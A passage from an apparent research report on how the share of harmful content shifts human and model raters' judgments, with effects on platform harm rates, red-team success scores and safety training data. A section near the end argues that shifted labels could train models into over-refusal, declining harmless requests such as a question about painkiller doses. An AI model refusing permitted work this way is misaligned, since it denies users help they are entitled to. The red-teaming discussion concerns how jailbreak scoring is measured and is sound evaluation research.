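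Prevalence may also have played a part. Annotators called more than half of the tweets offensive, presumably a far higher share than most of them see on an ordinary day online. Starting the batch may therefore have been like a sudden rise in prevalence, which in the dots experiments made people more reluctant to call a dot blue. The data are not enough to test this, because the researchers did not vary the share of offensive tweets and each tweet had the same position for everyone who labelled it. Because of the drift, though, a platform whose raters flag less after a change to the queue needs a comparison group whose queue stayed the same to tell whether the change was the cause.

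### The item before

An annotator's answer can also depend on the item just before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for this effect in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, using text that crowd workers had labelled, though none of it concerned harm. They predicted each answer from the worker's previous answer and a reference answer, usually an expert's. If order makes no difference, including the previous answer should not improve the prediction.

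In yes-or-no tasks, workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next. When they judged which of two events came first, answering "true" lowered the odds of another "true" by about 43% among the more accurate workers. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, it lowered the odds by about 16%. One possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, in which a person who expects half the answers to be "true" may feel that a "true" is due after a few "false" ones. Scores for translation quality instead moved towards the previous score.

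When harm becomes rare, it matters a great deal whether raters tend to switch from their previous answer or repeat it. Suppose harm raters switch as much as the workers who put events in order, and that they flag a borderline message 50% of the time after answering "harmless". They would then flag it 36% of the time after answering "harmful". On average, they would flag it 43% of the time in a queue where half of their previous answers were "harmful", and 49% of the time in a queue where only 5% were. They would therefore be about six percentage points more likely to flag the message when harm was rare, although their view of it had not changed. If they instead tended to repeat their previous answer, as in the translation task, they would flag it less often when harm was rare.

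It is unclear which pattern would hold for harm. In the dataset closest in subject, workers rated news headlines for emotions such as anger, disgust and fear, and there was no reliable effect among accurate workers. But these workers gave six other ratings between consecutive anger ratings, which may have interrupted the sequence.

Averaging over more people did not remove the effect of the previous item in the translation data, because everyone scored the translations in the same order. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a poor one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than translations that followed a good one. With fifteen workers, the gap was still 0.12. Among good workers, the effect shrank by about two-thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item batch, so people who rate all day might show less of it than crowd workers who do one short batch.

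### What people have seen before

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 Americans to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About 77% said they had witnessed toxic content online. With other traits held constant, their odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic were 0.78 times those of everyone else. For the 29% who had been targets of toxic content, the odds were 1.48 times those of people who had not. If someone would otherwise call a comment toxic half the time, these ratios correspond to 44% for a witness and 60% for a target.

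Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses compare a new comment with worse ones they have seen, while targets empathize with the person receiving it. Range-frequency theory would predict the first effect. But the link between past experience and ratings is a correlation, and the researchers asked about past experience after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced the answers.

People's thresholds may also affect what they say about their past. Someone who is quick to call things toxic will probably also be quick to say they have been a target, which could account for some of the 1.48 ratio. The same bias cannot explain the result for witnesses, because people with low thresholds would then be more likely to report witnessing toxic content, and the ratio would be above 1. A more plausible alternative is that people who aren't easily offended spend more time in places where others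 are rude.

Maurer and colleagues reanalysed about 16% of these data with a model that allowed for differences between individual annotators and comments. In that model, having been a target mattered only in combination with a person's opinion of technology's effect on society. This casts some doubt on the original figure, but less than it might seem, because the model also controlled for whether the person wanted the comment removed. That is nearly the same judgment as whether the comment is toxic, so it left little for past experience to explain.

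Comparing datasets can't isolate a prevalence effect, because too much else differs between them. Kumar and colleagues chose comments that people disagree about, and half of them scored above 0.6 on Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scale. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels, limited such comments to 30% to spare the raters. The two groups of raters therefore saw quite different shares of apparent harm, but they were also different people and read different comments.

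### Desensitization

*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two surveys of Poles with an experiment on 76 people. According to International Business Times, the experiment's participants were students who read five pages from online forums, supposedly to judge the design. Those given what the researchers call desensitization training were afterwards less sensitive to hate speech than a control group. The surveys also linked frequent exposure to lower sensitivity. *How social media users perceive different forms of online hate speech* (Schmid, 2022), an interview-based study, found hints of lower sensitivity among heavy users of social media.

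These studies are about students and ordinary users, and evidence on moderators is hard to find. A moderator who no longer finds a slur upsetting may still recognise it as a violation, so a weaker emotional reaction does not necessarily mean that the moderator judges text more leniently.

After a filter removes the worst messages, a desensitized moderator would probably remain lenient for some time, while one who compares each message with the last hundred would soon become stricter. An experiment cannot distinguish desensitization from comparison with recent items if it measures people only while they are exposed to hate speech or just afterwards.

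People who often see harmful content do not necessarily learn how common it is. In a survey that questioned Austrians twice, about two months apart, how often they encountered online hate had no effect on how widespread they thought it was, according to a University of Vienna article by Barr. If moderators are similar, they might not learn the base rate of harm in their queue even after months of reading it. Experience alone would then be less likely to keep them from flagging milder messages as harm becomes rare.

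### Labelling the same message twice

The most direct way to check whether a rater's threshold has moved is to have them label the same message again. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran) examines how consistently people label hate speech over time, and includes raters working in a second language, in which offensive phrases tend to seem weaker. It notes that most work on annotated text assumes stable labels, although people's judgments are rarely consistent. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should measure how often annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other.

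However, a rate of self-agreement does not show whether a rater's threshold has shifted. A rater who changes 20 of 100 answers has a self-agreement rate of 80%, whichever direction the changes go. If half go in each direction, the rater is inconsistent but has not become stricter. If all 20 go from "harmless" to "harmful", the threshold has clearly fallen. Even a clear shift would not be evidence that prevalence affects judgment unless the mix of surrounding messages had changed between the two occasions.

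### Concept creep

The meanings of words such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" have widened over several decades. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam named this "concept creep". He distinguished vertical creep, in which a concept comes to include milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it comes to include new kinds of cases. Calling a single rude remark "bullying" would be an example of vertical creep, and using the word for behavior in offices as well as playgrounds would be an example of horizontal creep.

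Experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest that people may count more things as examples of a problem as it becomes rarer. This could explain some vertical creep. If serious violence becomes rare, a shove may start to look violent. It explains horizontal creep much less well, because the experiments moved a boundary along a single scale, from purple to blue or from harmless to threatening, and gave people no reason to count a different kind of act.

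A participant's idea of blue shifted within minutes, while concept creep happens partly between generations, as children learn a word in the broader sense adults now use. Campaigners, lawmakers and psychologists also broaden definitions on purpose, often for good reasons. And some concepts have widened without a clear fall in the thing they describe. For example, successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders have added diagnoses, but there is little sign that mental illness was becoming rare at the time.

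It can be hard to tell whether a harm has become rarer, because measured rates depend on how the harm is defined. If a survey counts more acts as bullying than it did twenty years ago, bullying may appear to have increased even though the acts people used to call bullying have become less common. Falling rates of harm probably contribute to concept creep, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

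People who use old labels can easily confuse a slow change in society's idea of harm with the faster effect of prevalence on raters. If raters approved a comment in 2016 and flag the same comment in 2026, the cause may be a prevalence effect from a queue with fewer serious violations, but it may also be a broader idea of harm in society or a revised policy.

### What is different about professional work

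Most participants in the text studies had little to guide them beyond their own idea of what "toxic" or "hateful" means, and they worked only briefly; the median participant in the study by Kumar and colleagues took 13 minutes. Professional moderators usually have a detailed policy, training, quality checks and a quota, and some of these should make any shift in their judgments smaller.

A written policy probably helps most with the widening of what people count as harmful. Participants who rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan without a policy disagreed at least slightly about 85% of them, so the surrounding comments could have influenced many of the ratings. But a policy doesn't help a moderator who misses a threat because they have stopped reading closely.

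Training should also keep annotators from widening their idea of harm, but it may leave them with the wrong threshold. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), new annotators saw the correct answer after each practice comment but none during the main task. If they resemble the novices who judged blood cells, they will keep the threshold they learned in practice, whether or not it suits the queue. If half the training examples are violations but only a twentieth of the queue is, they will flag too much at first. Frequent audits that show them their individual errors would gradually correct this, but might eventually make them flag too little.

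The effect of quotas is harder to predict. The annotators in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* took a median of about 10 seconds per comment in a pilot, twice as long as the students spent on each research proposal. If slower decisions protect people from the shift, even fairly busy raters may be less affected than those students. But a quota also gives raters a reason to choose whichever answer is quicker. Participants in the study by Kumar and colleagues had to say what kind of toxicity a comment contained unless they rated it "not at all toxic". A form like this gives a hurried moderator a reason to pass borderline messages, however common harmful messages are. If a platform introduced the form in the same month as a new filter, the resulting change in ratings could easily be mistaken for an effect of low prevalence.

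Treating one kind of error as worse than the other shifts a rater's best threshold by the same amount at every prevalence, so it doesn't change how far the threshold should move when prevalence changes. For a rater with a d' of 2 who treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is −1.10 when half the items are harmful and 0 when a tenth are. For a rater with the same d' who treats both errors as equally bad, it goes from 0 to 1.10. The first rater flags more in both queues, but both thresholds should rise by 1.10. A manager who tells moderators to worry more about missed threats can therefore expect them to flag more overall and to respond no less to changes in prevalence.

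These predictions about professional work extrapolate from experiments on cells, dots and shapes, and a single experiment on real comments could overturn them.

### Language models as raters

Language models now do some of this rating, and the mix of items can affect them too if they read many at once. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences, of which 5% to 50% were harmful, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. Much like people who search luggage, the models missed a larger share of the harmful sentences when these were rare. As the harmful share rose to 50%, they missed a smaller share but got worse at recognising harmless sentences. Performance peaked when about 25% of the text was harmful, but only on a score that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless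 sentences. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current ones, which may behave differently. A platform can avoid the problem by giving a model one item per prompt, because the rest of the queue then can't influence the answer. The model may still set a poor threshold, though. When one of the models judged sentences individually, it labelled 71% of them as hate speech in a dataset where the true figure was 38%.

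## Effects on harm rates, red-team scores and training data

If the frequency of harm shifts raters' thresholds, the shift will affect anything built from their labels, including a platform's published harm rate and an AI model's training data. No study seems to have traced a shift through to these results, so the effects are mostly deduced from hypothetical numbers. However, platforms and researchers have observed that other changes in labelling, such as new training for reviewers or a different layout of the questions, alter published harm rates and trained models.

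### A fall in harm that the flags may not show

Take a platform where 10% of posts are harmful. Its raters judge a random sample, catching 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones, so they flag 10.8% of the sample in total. A new filter then cuts the true share to 2%. What the raters flag next depends on their threshold:

| Threshold after the filter | Hits | False alarms | Flagged | Corrected with the old error rates |
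|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 2% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Lowered | 97% | 8% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| Raised | 78% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.06% |

Sensitivity is about the same in every row (a d' of roughly 3.3). The lowered threshold is about 0.6 standard deviations below the old one, a bigger shift than for research proposals but a smaller one than for coloured dots. The raised threshold is about 0.5 standard deviations above the old one, almost exactly the rise that the formula for the best threshold gives.

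Harm has fallen by 80%, but with the lowered threshold the flagged share falls by only 9%, and the platform might conclude that its filter hardly works. Even a steady threshold understates the improvement, because raters still flag 2% of the harmless posts. The raised threshold gives nearly the right answer, but only because the two kinds of mistake happen to almost cancel out. In 10,000 posts, the raters miss 44 harmful ones and wrongly flag 49 harmless ones.

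The standard correction for such mistakes comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the true share of harmful posts,

flagged rate = H × p + F × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate − F) / (H − F)

For the first sample, this gives (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 10%, which is correct. But if the threshold moves and the platform keeps using the old error rates, it estimates 8.8% with the lowered threshold or 0.06% with the raised one, when the true rate is 2%. With the raised threshold, the correction turns a nearly accurate figure into one about 35 times too low.

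Changes in the false-alarm rate cause nearly all of the error in the corrected figure. At a true share of 2%, there are 49 harmless posts for every harmful one, so one extra percentage point of false alarms adds 1.1 points to the corrected figure, while one extra point of hits adds only 0.02. If the threshold had risen slightly further, the raters would have flagged less than 2% of the sample and the formula would have given a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets negative results to zero, and a platform that did the same would report that it had no harmful content left.

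The formula works again once H and F are updated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set of items whose true labels are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing old error rates assumes the judge has not changed, and that the correction becomes unstable when H and F are close together. Both papers are about AI judges, and a developer can keep using the same version of a model, which isn't possible with people.

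Measuring error rates again requires many labeled posts. To estimate a false-alarm rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, a platform would need to check roughly 3,000 harmless posts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had only 48 calibration items for each of the two conditions it compared, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. The people who supply the true labels may also shift their thresholds if they check a random part of the same sample, because harm is as rare in their part as in what the raters see.

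### How platforms estimate harm

Large platforms estimate harm rates from samples and usually publish them as a share of views. Facebook samples content in proportion to how often people see it, then labels the sample to find how much of it breaks the rules. A post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one.

Meta has reported several times that a change in labelling moved its figures. In 2024, the measured share of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose after Meta improved the training of the people who label its samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) says the rise did not mean that the platform had more of this content. In the third quarter of 2025, measured nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, as did bullying on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)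 attributes this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows. In the next quarter, measured nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same reason.

This shows that the way reviewers label a sample can change an official harm rate by half, although none of it is a prevalence effect and the explanations are Meta's own. Meta could report the change in training because it knew when it had made it. If reviewers' threshold drifted because harm had become rarer, there would be no such record, and the company would probably look for the cause in the content on the platform.

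According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, nudity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, down from 0.10–0.11%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had announced in March that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If those tools helped label the samples, part of the fall could come from the change in how content was labeled.

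YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which is based on reviewers' judgments of a sample of views. Google's *Transparency Report* shows the rate falling from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. Policy changes also affect it. Stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

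Such low rates limit how much YouTube's reviewers can have widened their idea of a violation. The published rate includes their false alarms, so they can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.09% of views in late 2024, far below the 8% in the example. Nearly all views are of videos that no reviewer would hesitate over. Still, if false alarms rose from just 0.01% to 0.03% of views, the published rate would go up by nearly a quarter.

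Missed violations are perhaps the greater worry at YouTube. Google commissioned the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method, and he found it statistically sound in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). He thought reviewing errors were unlikely to be common, partly because reviewers get feedback from tests and audits. He did not evaluate the quality of the reviews, though he advised YouTube to check regularly that they stay reliable. In the laboratory, however, feedback makes people miss a larger share of rare targets. If it has the same effect on YouTube's reviewers, the violative view rate has fallen less since 2017 than the published figures show.

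The reviewers' queue also depends on how YouTube draws the sample. A classifier sorts videos by risk, and YouTube samples the riskier groups more heavily. In an example that Barnett modelled on the real system, the safest group had 80% of the views but made up only about half of the sample. YouTube adjusts these proportions every day and weights the results so that uneven sampling does not bias the total. But weighting can't correct for a change in the reviewers' thresholds. If a better classifier doubled the share of violations in the sample, those thresholds could shift even though nothing on the platform had changed.

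*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Sampling by risk score as well as by views made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. A language model now labels each sampled item in a separate prompt, so the other items probably don't directly influence its answers. People still supply the labels that Pinterest uses to approve and monitor the model, and they check a random part of each day's sample.

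Dobi and colleagues use the same equation for the flagged rate and draw the same conclusion about false alarms. If 0.1% of views are violating, a labeller who flags 90% of those views and only 0.1% of the rest reports nearly twice the true rate. Experts who review the false alarms usually find borderline material, which is where labels change when the threshold shifts. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when false alarms exceed roughly a tenth of the measured rate. It estimates the error rates from recent checks to avoid relying on outdated ones.

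Pinterest also treats sudden rises as suspect until somebody relabels the same items. This would catch an abrupt change in the labeller but might miss a slow one, because the alarms compare one week with another and detect only changes of about 5% or more. A drift of 2% a week could stay below that level and still add up to 67% over six months.

Outside researchers face similar problems when they compare harm across years. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* estimated that 6.25% of comments in large Reddit communities broke common norms in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020–21. Classifiers flagged suspicious comments, and crowd workers checked a sample of them. The margins of error overlap (5.36–7.13% and 2.50–6.26%), so chance alone could explain the fall. Even with narrower margins, the comparison would be valid only if the workers applied the same threshold to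 both sets.

### Scores of an old and a new model

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) counts as having produced harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. The expected score is H × a + F × (1 − a), where a is the true success rate, H is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful, and F is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful. The score therefore depends on the judge's errors as well as on the model.

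In their example, half of the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the attacks on each. Yet the judge's labels give a success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. To produce these rates, the judge must flag 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A fair comparison between models therefore requires more than a judge who is equally accurate on both.

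Chouldechova and colleagues focus mainly on judges that respond differently to different models' styles. For instance, earlier researchers found that two automatic judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one. A human scorer whose threshold depends on the batch would cause the same problem even if the models being compared wrote in the same style.

Consider 300 responses from an old model, of which 150 are clear successes for the attacker, 60 are borderline and 90 are refusals. The developer fixes most of the clear failures, and the new model gives 15 clear successes, 60 borderline responses and 225 refusals. The table lets the threshold fall as far as it did for research proposals, where young adults' rejections went from 33% to 50%, or rise by the same amount:

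| Batch and threshold | Borderline responses counted as successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 of 60 | 57% |
| New model, same threshold | 20 of 60 | 12% |
| New model, lowered threshold | 30 of 60 | 15% |
| New model, raised threshold | 12 of 60 | 9% |

The improvement is obvious in every case, so a developer who only wants to know whether a big fix worked is unlikely to be misled. Small differences are easier to misjudge. For example, a third version might have 9 clear successes and the same number of borderline responses as the second. If scorers judged the third version on its own, with the lowered threshold, it would get 13%. If they judged the second version mixed in with the old model's responses, they would have no reason to change their threshold, and it would get 12%. The third version would look worse despite being safer. Rescoring old outputs together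 with new ones would reveal the problem.

A modest shift in a judge's threshold for harm changes only the verdicts on borderline responses, so the share of these responses limits the error. That share can be high. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an earlier study. They judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. With a test set like this, the score depends mostly on where the judge sets the threshold.

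Some red teams make several attempts at each goal and count a success if any attempt works. This increases the effect of false alarms. With ten independent attempts per goal, a scorer with a false-alarm rate of 2% would wrongly report success for 18% of the goals for which every attempt failed. At a false-alarm rate of 8%, it would do so for 57%. In practice, repeated attempts at one goal produce similar responses, so the errors would be less independent and both percentages would be lower.

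### Agreement and rubrics in red-team scoring

Recent studies report high agreement among people who score attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports agreement of 0.823, where 1 is perfect, among three annotators who labeled the 400 responses in *JailbreakQR* as "failed", "partially successful" or "successful". *JailMeter* (2026) reports 0.86 among three annotators on 100 responses. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts followed a written rubric and gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations.

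High agreement between raters is weak evidence that their thresholds for harm have stayed the same. Raters who work through the same batch see the same mix of responses, so their thresholds may move together and leave agreement as high as before. Some checks also use an artificial mix. For *JALMBench* (2025), two graduate students scored 180 responses, half of which an automatic judge had counted as successful attacks, and agreed almost perfectly (0.96). Nobody tested whether they would have scored the same responses the same way in a batch where one in twenty was a success.

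A more detailed rubric might reduce the shift in judgments. Mu compared six automatic judges, most of them running on the same language model, and the two that agreed best with human labels break the decision into parts. One of these, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human verdict on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses in two datasets. A judge that gave a single overall verdict matched on 85.5% of the second dataset, but human labelers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it counted.

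That judge's results also show why the share of successes matters even when the threshold is steady. Based on the published figures, its hit rate was about 75% and its false-alarm rate about 12%. It reported a success rate of 26%, less than a fifth above the 22% given by the human labels. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 5%, it would report about 15%, almost three times the true rate.

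Rubrics would plausibly help human scorers too, but Mu's comparison did not test this. "Does the response name the chemical?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the response harmful?" However, rubrics usually still require some judgments of degree. StrongReject, the other judge that did well, rates how specific and convincing a response is, and a person's idea of "specific" could also shift after reading a hundred vague answers.

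### From shifted labels to a biased classifier

A safety classifier learns from labels how likely a rater is to flag a given text. Raters' random mistakes largely average out over thousands of examples, but neither averaging nor a majority vote removes a shift in judgment that they all share.

Training can magnify the shift. If raters flag a certain kind of insult 45% of the time, a classifier that removes posts above a predicted probability of 50% will not remove it. If the raters' threshold fell as much as it did for research proposals, they would flag the insult 62% of the time, and the classifier would start to remove every example of it. Developers usually test a classifier on part of the labelled data that they held back from training, but those labels contain the same shift, so the test would not reveal the problem.

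Studies that directly tested classifiers trained on labels shifted by prevalence have used images, not harmful text. The closest evidence for text is from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which varied how the questions were presented to annotators and then examined models trained on the resulting labels. In the study, 917 Americans labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five versions of the task. One version put both questions on a single screen. Two used a separate screen for each question, and in the other two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

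Across the five versions, the share of "hate speech" labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share of "offensive" labels from 51.6% to 59.0%, although the tweets were the same. The single-screen version had the lowest share of both. Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model that developers often adapted for such tasks at the time, on each set of labels. When the models judged new tweets for offensive language, the one trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four (0.68 to 0.75) than those four did with one another (0.86 or above).

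So a choice unrelated to the tweets can affect a model's behaviour. The results for hate speech are more reassuring. The majority labels from different versions agreed poorly (0.48 to 0.60), but the models trained on them agreed much better (0.75 to 0.84), as one would expect if much of the disagreement was random and averaged out in training. This is also a reason to worry more about shifts that annotators share, which would not average out, than about ordinary inconsistency.

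The choice of raters also affects classifiers. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected 40,000 ratings of posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Members of the group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders more often called a post toxic. A classifier trained on the group members' labels outperformed a general-purpose OpenAI model by 5.5% on new posts. The test also treated group members' labels as correct, so the result partly shows that a classifier reproduces the standards of the people who labelled its data.

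A shift could compound if a platform retrains its filter on raters' labels of the content that the filter left in the queue. In the earlier range-frequency example, a filter that removed everything above severity 7 lowered the raters' boundary to 3.5. A new filter trained on those labels would remove everything above 3.5, and the raters' boundary would fall to 1.75. In practice, a written policy and user complaints would probably stop this early.

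The low-prevalence effect would work the other way, because raters who miss more harm when it is rare would produce a more lenient filter. That filter would let more harm into the queue and make raters stricter again. If platforms retrain often, the threshold for calling content harmful is therefore more likely to keep falling than to keep rising. This is a deduction, and no platform seems to have published data that would test it.

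### When a shift cancels out in a comparison

Much of the data that trains AI models to be safe consists of choices between two answers. Developers usually assume that each answer has a score r for how good the rater finds it, and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50% and σ(1) is about 73%. If rare harm makes every answer seem worse by the same amount d, the difference becomes (r_A − d) − (r_B − d), which is still r_A − r_B. A rater who has become stricter can still tell which of two answers is less harmful, so prevalence should affect comparisons much less than separate verdicts.

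They are not completely safe, because the shift may differ between answers. In range-frequency theory, a queue crowded with mild items stretches the differences among mild items and compresses those among severe ones. The table uses the earlier example, in which range and rank count equally and the upper half of the scale shrinks to 6% of the queue. It also assumes that each gap of 0.1 in judged severity adds 1 to the difference between the scores:

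| Severity of the two answers | Judged gap, balanced queue | Judged gap, sparse queue | Rater picks the milder, balanced queue | Rater picks the milder, sparse queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 88% | 95% |
| 7 and 9 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 88% | 75% |

The order of the answers never reverses, but a model trained on choices from the sparse queue would overestimate the difference between mildly objectionable answers and underestimate the difference between dangerous ones.

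When raters judge answers one at a time, there is no second answer to cancel a shift in their threshold for harm. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that human feedback on AI models has mostly used yes-or-no ratings and that safety projects increasingly use scales of severity. If a developer asks "Is this answer safe?" about each answer separately, a lower threshold produces more unsafe labels, as it does in a moderation queue. This happens even if the same form also asks which answer is better.

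Scores on a scale preserve some of the differences between answers when raters become stricter. If a rater's scores for two answers rise from 1 and 3 to 2 and 4, the gap is still two points. But if the scale ends at 4, scores of 2 and 4 can only rise to 3 and 4, which reduces the gap to one point. Averages are affected more, because a batch of answers rated after harm became rare will get a higher average harm score than an equally harmful batch rated before.

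The effect on ties, such as those in the *SHARD* study, depends on what the rater means by a tie. A uniform shift in judgments has no effect if the rater declares a tie when two answers seem about equally harmful. But a rater who declares a tie because both answers seem acceptable is judging each against a threshold for harm, and when that threshold falls, some of these ties become preferences against the answer that seems slightly more harmful.

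### Whether stricter raters lead to over-refusal

The shift is least likely to cancel out when one of the two answers is a refusal. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. One answer gives the figure with a warning, and the other declines. When harm is rare, the informative answer may look more suspicious to raters, but the refusal is very unlikely to, because it contains nothing that could be harmful.

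Suppose the rater scores each answer as its helpfulness minus its apparent harm. If the informative answer has a helpfulness of 2 and an apparent harm of 1, and the refusal has 0 for both, the rater prefers the informative answer with probability σ(1), or 73%. This probability falls to 50% if the informative answer's apparent harm rises to 2, and to 27% if it rises to 3. A model trained on the choices made when apparent harm is 3 would learn to refuse a question that most raters originally wanted it to answer.

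A lowered threshold for harm could therefore lead to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues warn that rating biases can carry over into the data used to make models safe and lead to false refusals. They mean habits such as using only the ends of a scale, not the effects of prevalence. They use the warning to motivate their method and do not test it. Over-refusal also has simpler possible causes, such as training data with too few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

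Successful safety training might make the problem worse. As a model improves, fewer of its answers are clearly harmful, and raters who get no feedback may start to mark down answers they used to accept. The next version would then refuse more, its answers would become milder still, and the developer would keep getting "unsafe" labels that seemed to justify further training. Raters who behave like the people searching luggage would instead pass some of the few harmful answers that remained, and the model would learn that those were acceptable.

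## Changing the queue, the feedback and the form of the answer

When Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rare, or offered a bonus for consistency, people's threshold for calling a dot blue still shifted. A platform can also change which items with known labels its raters see, what feedback they get on their mistakes, and whether they answer yes or no, give a probability or choose between two items. Many of these changes lower the threshold for calling something harmful, which helps raters who miss too much but makes over-flagging worse. Nobody seems to have tested these changes on people who rate harmful text, and the best evidence comes from studies of people who label blood cells.

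### Balancing the gold items

Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, the app that Wolfe used for his study of skin lesions. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. Two-thirds of the images simulated an ordinary queue. Blasts made up 20% of these, and participants never learned the right answers. The other third were gold items, which looked the same, but the app showed the correct answer after the participant responded. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for about half of the participants and 50% for the rest.

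When 20% of the gold items were blasts, people missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the ordinary queue and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. When the gold items were balanced, people missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more normal cells, so the two error rates were much closer. The ordinary queue had the same mix of images in both cases.

The gold items probably worked by changing which mistakes people heard about. If 20% of the gold items are blasts, someone who misses 37.5% of blasts and wrongly flags 12.5% of normal cells will hear about 7 or 8 misses and 10 false alarms per 100 items, which suggests they are slightly too quick to see blasts. If 50% are blasts, the same person will hear about roughly 19 misses and 6 false alarms, which suggests they are much too slow to see them.

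However, balancing the gold items also raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30%, because gold items were a third of everything people saw. It changed the incentives too. The prizes, which ranged from $1 to $30, depended only on the gold items, so anyone who wanted to win had a reason to judge every image as if half of them were blasts. Feedback is probably the main cause, since prevalence made no reliable difference in Wolfe's blocks without feedback, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the overall share and the prizes. This matters to a platform that uses fewer gold items. If they were a twentieth of the queue, balancing them would raise the overall share only from 20% to 21.5%, and raters would get feedback on one item in twenty.

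Balanced gold items can also shift the threshold. In Wolfe's study, people who got feedback on blocks with 50% melanomas had a lower threshold than people who saw the same share without feedback. With 20% melanomas, feedback raised the threshold. Wolfe suggests that there must be some prevalence at which feedback doesn't change the average threshold. Nobody has found this prevalence, and it may well differ between tasks.

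Two of the six researchers on the blood-cell experiment, Epping and Erik Duhaime, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, which created DiagnosUs. The company sells labels and has an interest in showing that it can correct them cheaply, so a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

### Averaging probabilities

Half of the participants used a slider to estimate the probability that the cell was a blast. Their score on gold items depended on the squared gap between this probability and the truth, so they would do best on average by reporting what they believed. If answers above 50% count as "blast", these participants individually missed about as many blasts as those who answered yes or no.

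The advantage of asking for probabilities appeared when Epping and colleagues pooled nine answers per image. With 20% blasts among the gold items, the majority vote missed 28% of the blasts, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. For example, suppose four people think a cell is 80% likely to be a blast and five think it is 40% likely. A majority vote gives "not a blast" by five to four, but the average probability is 58%, which gives "blast".

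A harm rater could use the same slider, but the wording of the question would matter, because gold items can be used to score answers to "How likely is it that this message breaks the rule?" but not to "How harmful is this message?"

### Recalibrating each person and then the crowd

If people's probabilities are consistently too low or too high, a platform can correct them after the fact. Epping and colleagues used this formula:

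ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

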